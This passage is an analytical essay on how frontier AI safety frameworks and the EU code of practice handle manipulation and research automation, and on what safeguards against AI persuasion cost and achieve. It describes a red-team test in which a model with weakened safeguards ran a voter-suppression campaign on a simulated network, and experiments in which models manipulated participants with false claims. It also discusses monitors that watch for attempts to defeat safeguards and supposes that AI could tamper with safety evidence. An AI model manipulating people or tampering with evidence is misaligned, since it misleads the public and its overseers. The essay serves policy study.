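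European rules still address persuasion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives makers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET explains that companies following the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't.

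OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this code, and so brought manipulation into its published policies about a year after it had dropped persuasion from them. OpenAI defines the risk as one "stemming from the strategic distortion of human behavior", with election interference as an example, but sets no levels for this risk and calls its approach exploratory. Its general definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes losses of $1 billion. Persuasion spread over a million conversations would rarely look like a single incident, even if it changed the result of an election.

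Anthropic's policies have a similar division. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no persuasion threshold. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation and rates models in tiers, according to the company's page of voluntary commitments. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a test in which Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos Preview with weakened safeguards run influence operations on a simulated social network with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the model ran a fake grassroots campaign to keep people from voting. This test is closer to the broad bar than a single-conversation test, but the audience was simulated.

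#### Google DeepMind's threshold and its test

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold in its main safety framework. It added the threshold in September 2025 and kept it in the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory too.

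The laboratory tests for harmful manipulation with the method used in the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes. Researchers record what participants think and randomly assign them to one of three conditions: a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model steered towards a goal without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. They then measure participants' attitudes again, test their behaviour with a choice such as a simulated investment, and tell them what the study was about.

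The models were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's test results on investments hold for elections.

The definition leaves two gaps. King contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which she defines as serving the listener's own interest. The AI in the 2026 experiments fits neither category well, because it gave people a lot of information, some of it false, to support a position someone else had chosen. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to do harm, but Altman's accidental scenario involves no such person.

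### Thresholds for research

Automated AI research has been in these policies for longer. METR's *Common elements of frontier AI safety policies*, which compares the first three frameworks, lists it with biological weapons and cyberattacks among the threats they cover.

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for research automation. A model reaches the lower one if people have used it to make AI development substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the higher one if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

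The company recommends how well developers should protect a model from theft at each threshold, using a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The recommended level is 3 for acceleration and 4 for full automation, but only "2+" for manipulation. The company recommends level 4 because it thinks someone with a stolen model and enough computing power could soon develop abilities far beyond those in all its other thresholds. It considers the harm from manipulation slower and thinks society can defend itself, so it doesn't want security that would hold back innovation.

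Anthropic considers its research threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the other, AI capabilities as a whole advance at double the rate one would expect without much help from AI, the automation of research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Double the rate means two years' progress in one. Because the gains multiply, this is a larger jump than it may seem:

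*normal year: 3 (more computing) × 3 (better algorithms) = 9*

*year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81*

Doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April to make this clear.

If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to submit any heavily redacted risk report to outside reviewers. If it were also clear that no competitor would soon have such a model, Anthropic would delay development until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. The commitment to delay lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

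OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, which includes the risks of AI self-improvement. A model in the top tier outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, which is close to the full research bar. Anthropic's second case could occur well below that bar, because people working with AI could double the pace while still choosing the questions themselves.

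| Policy | Research automation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | AI self-improvement is a tracked category | None since April 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Three tiers, under loss of control | A definition, but no tiers; monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Two thresholds: substantial acceleration, and full automation of any team's work | One exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation |
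| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled rate of progress | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tiers for risks including loss of control | Tiers for risks including harmful manipulation |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Not one of the four mandatory risks, though loss of control is | Harmful manipulation is a mandatory risk |

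### Safeguards against persuasion

A threshold determines when a company has to act, but the company still needs a safeguard that works. The experiments give some evidence on three safeguards: limits on what an AI can write, labels, and rules on accuracy.

#### Shorter and slower messages

Limiting the AI to about 51 words every 92 seconds removed its lead over coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues report that without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second.

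The slower AI still moved people about as far as the coached debaters did (9.7 points), which was roughly 70% of what the unrestricted AI achieved. An operator could make up for the loss by reaching about 43% more people (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), and a program can hold other conversations while it waits. The limit therefore removes AI's advantage within a conversation but not its ability to hold many conversations at once.

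A rule limiting the length and speed of chatbot messages would greatly inconvenience ordinary users. Someone who asked a chatbot to explain a tax form in 294 words would get the answer in six messages over about nine minutes. A regulator would have to apply the limit only to persuasion, which is difficult to distinguish from explanation when AI persuades by explaining. A rule for registered political campaigns would be easier to apply and would inconvenience the public little. But many campaigns already keep their messages short, and a covert operation could run an open model without any limit. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so a rule on only one might have less effect.

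#### Labels

Labelling a message as AI-written places almost no burden on users, but research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that it did not make the message less persuasive. Labels may still work by making people less willing to listen at all. That would protect people who don't want to be canvassed by a machine, but it would also penalise honest operators who label their messages.

A more specific notice might work better, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of political bias did. A label naming who is paying for a conversation and what they want would give listeners a similar reason for caution, although nobody has shown that it would work as well. Any label fails when a person passes on the AI's words as their own. Labels may also become less effective as AI-written text becomes normal, because people stop noticing a warning that appears on everything.

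#### Accuracy

Accuracy rules address misinformation, a separate harm from persuasion itself. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, so a model barred from making them could use true ones instead and lose little influence. Its listeners would be better informed, which is worthwhile even if just as many change their minds. But a model could still make as many claims as before and mislead people with a one-sided selection of facts.

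Automated checking also makes mistakes. Suppose a model makes 37 claims in a conversation, 10% of which are false, and a checker blocks 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On average, it would block about three false claims, let 0.7 through and remove 1.7 true ones. These rates are invented, but ordinary users of a real checker would notice slower answers, missing facts and more refusals on disputed subjects, where the checker is least reliable. The company that ran the checker would decide what counted as true, and so gain some of the power over public debate that the rule was supposed to limit.

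#### Testing and monitoring

Testing models before release has no downside for users except some delay, and Google DeepMind has shown that it is feasible. Testing can fail if it covers the wrong subject, or if the company finds a problem and releases the model anyway. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider whether rivals' public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add less risk. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release.

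Monitoring after release can catch organised abuse that no laboratory test would reveal, but it means that software, and sometimes staff, read private conversations. It also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models as they use tools takes about 20% as much as running them. That system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, so it would need new detectors to recognise manipulation.

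Testing and accuracy rules are the best justified of these measures, since both make AI persuasion more honest or more visible with tolerable drawbacks. None of these measures would stop someone who runs an open model on their own machines.

### Whether the policies assume an order

None of the three companies justifies its thresholds by predicting that AI will out-research humans before it out-persuades them. Anthropic comes closest when it compares AI research with research in energy, robotics and weapons. It says AI research "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and is easier to assess than those other fields, but it doesn't compare AI research with persuasion.

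Safety policies treat persuasion and research automation differently partly because research automation is easier to measure. A company can track it in its own records, and Google DeepMind plans to use such information because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Testing persuasion requires thousands of participants, but by the earlier estimate, paying enough of them to detect a difference of one point would cost about £28,000, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models.

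Research automation has also proved hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. The current version is no easier to apply. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling for Opus 5.5 in September, but METR estimated roughly a doubling a few weeks later.

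A better explanation is that the companies rank dangers by how fast they could spread. Anthropic argues that automated AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly, and Google DeepMind justifies lighter security against manipulation partly on the grounds that the harm would be slower. This is a sensible way to allocate expensive precautions, but it doesn't account for when AI will gain each ability. A slow harm that starts several years earlier can still do great damage before a faster one begins. The social defences that Google DeepMind counts on also depend on public judgement, which persuasion could impair.

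The policies are therefore better suited to a world where AI out-researches humans before it out-persuades them, whichever order their writers expect. Anthropic recommends that developers treat key safety evidence as suspect once AI can automate research, because AI systems might by then be skilled enough at deception and manipulation to have tampered with it. If persuasion came first, a model could have those skills before it reached the research threshold, when the people assessing it would not yet be treating that evidence as suspect.
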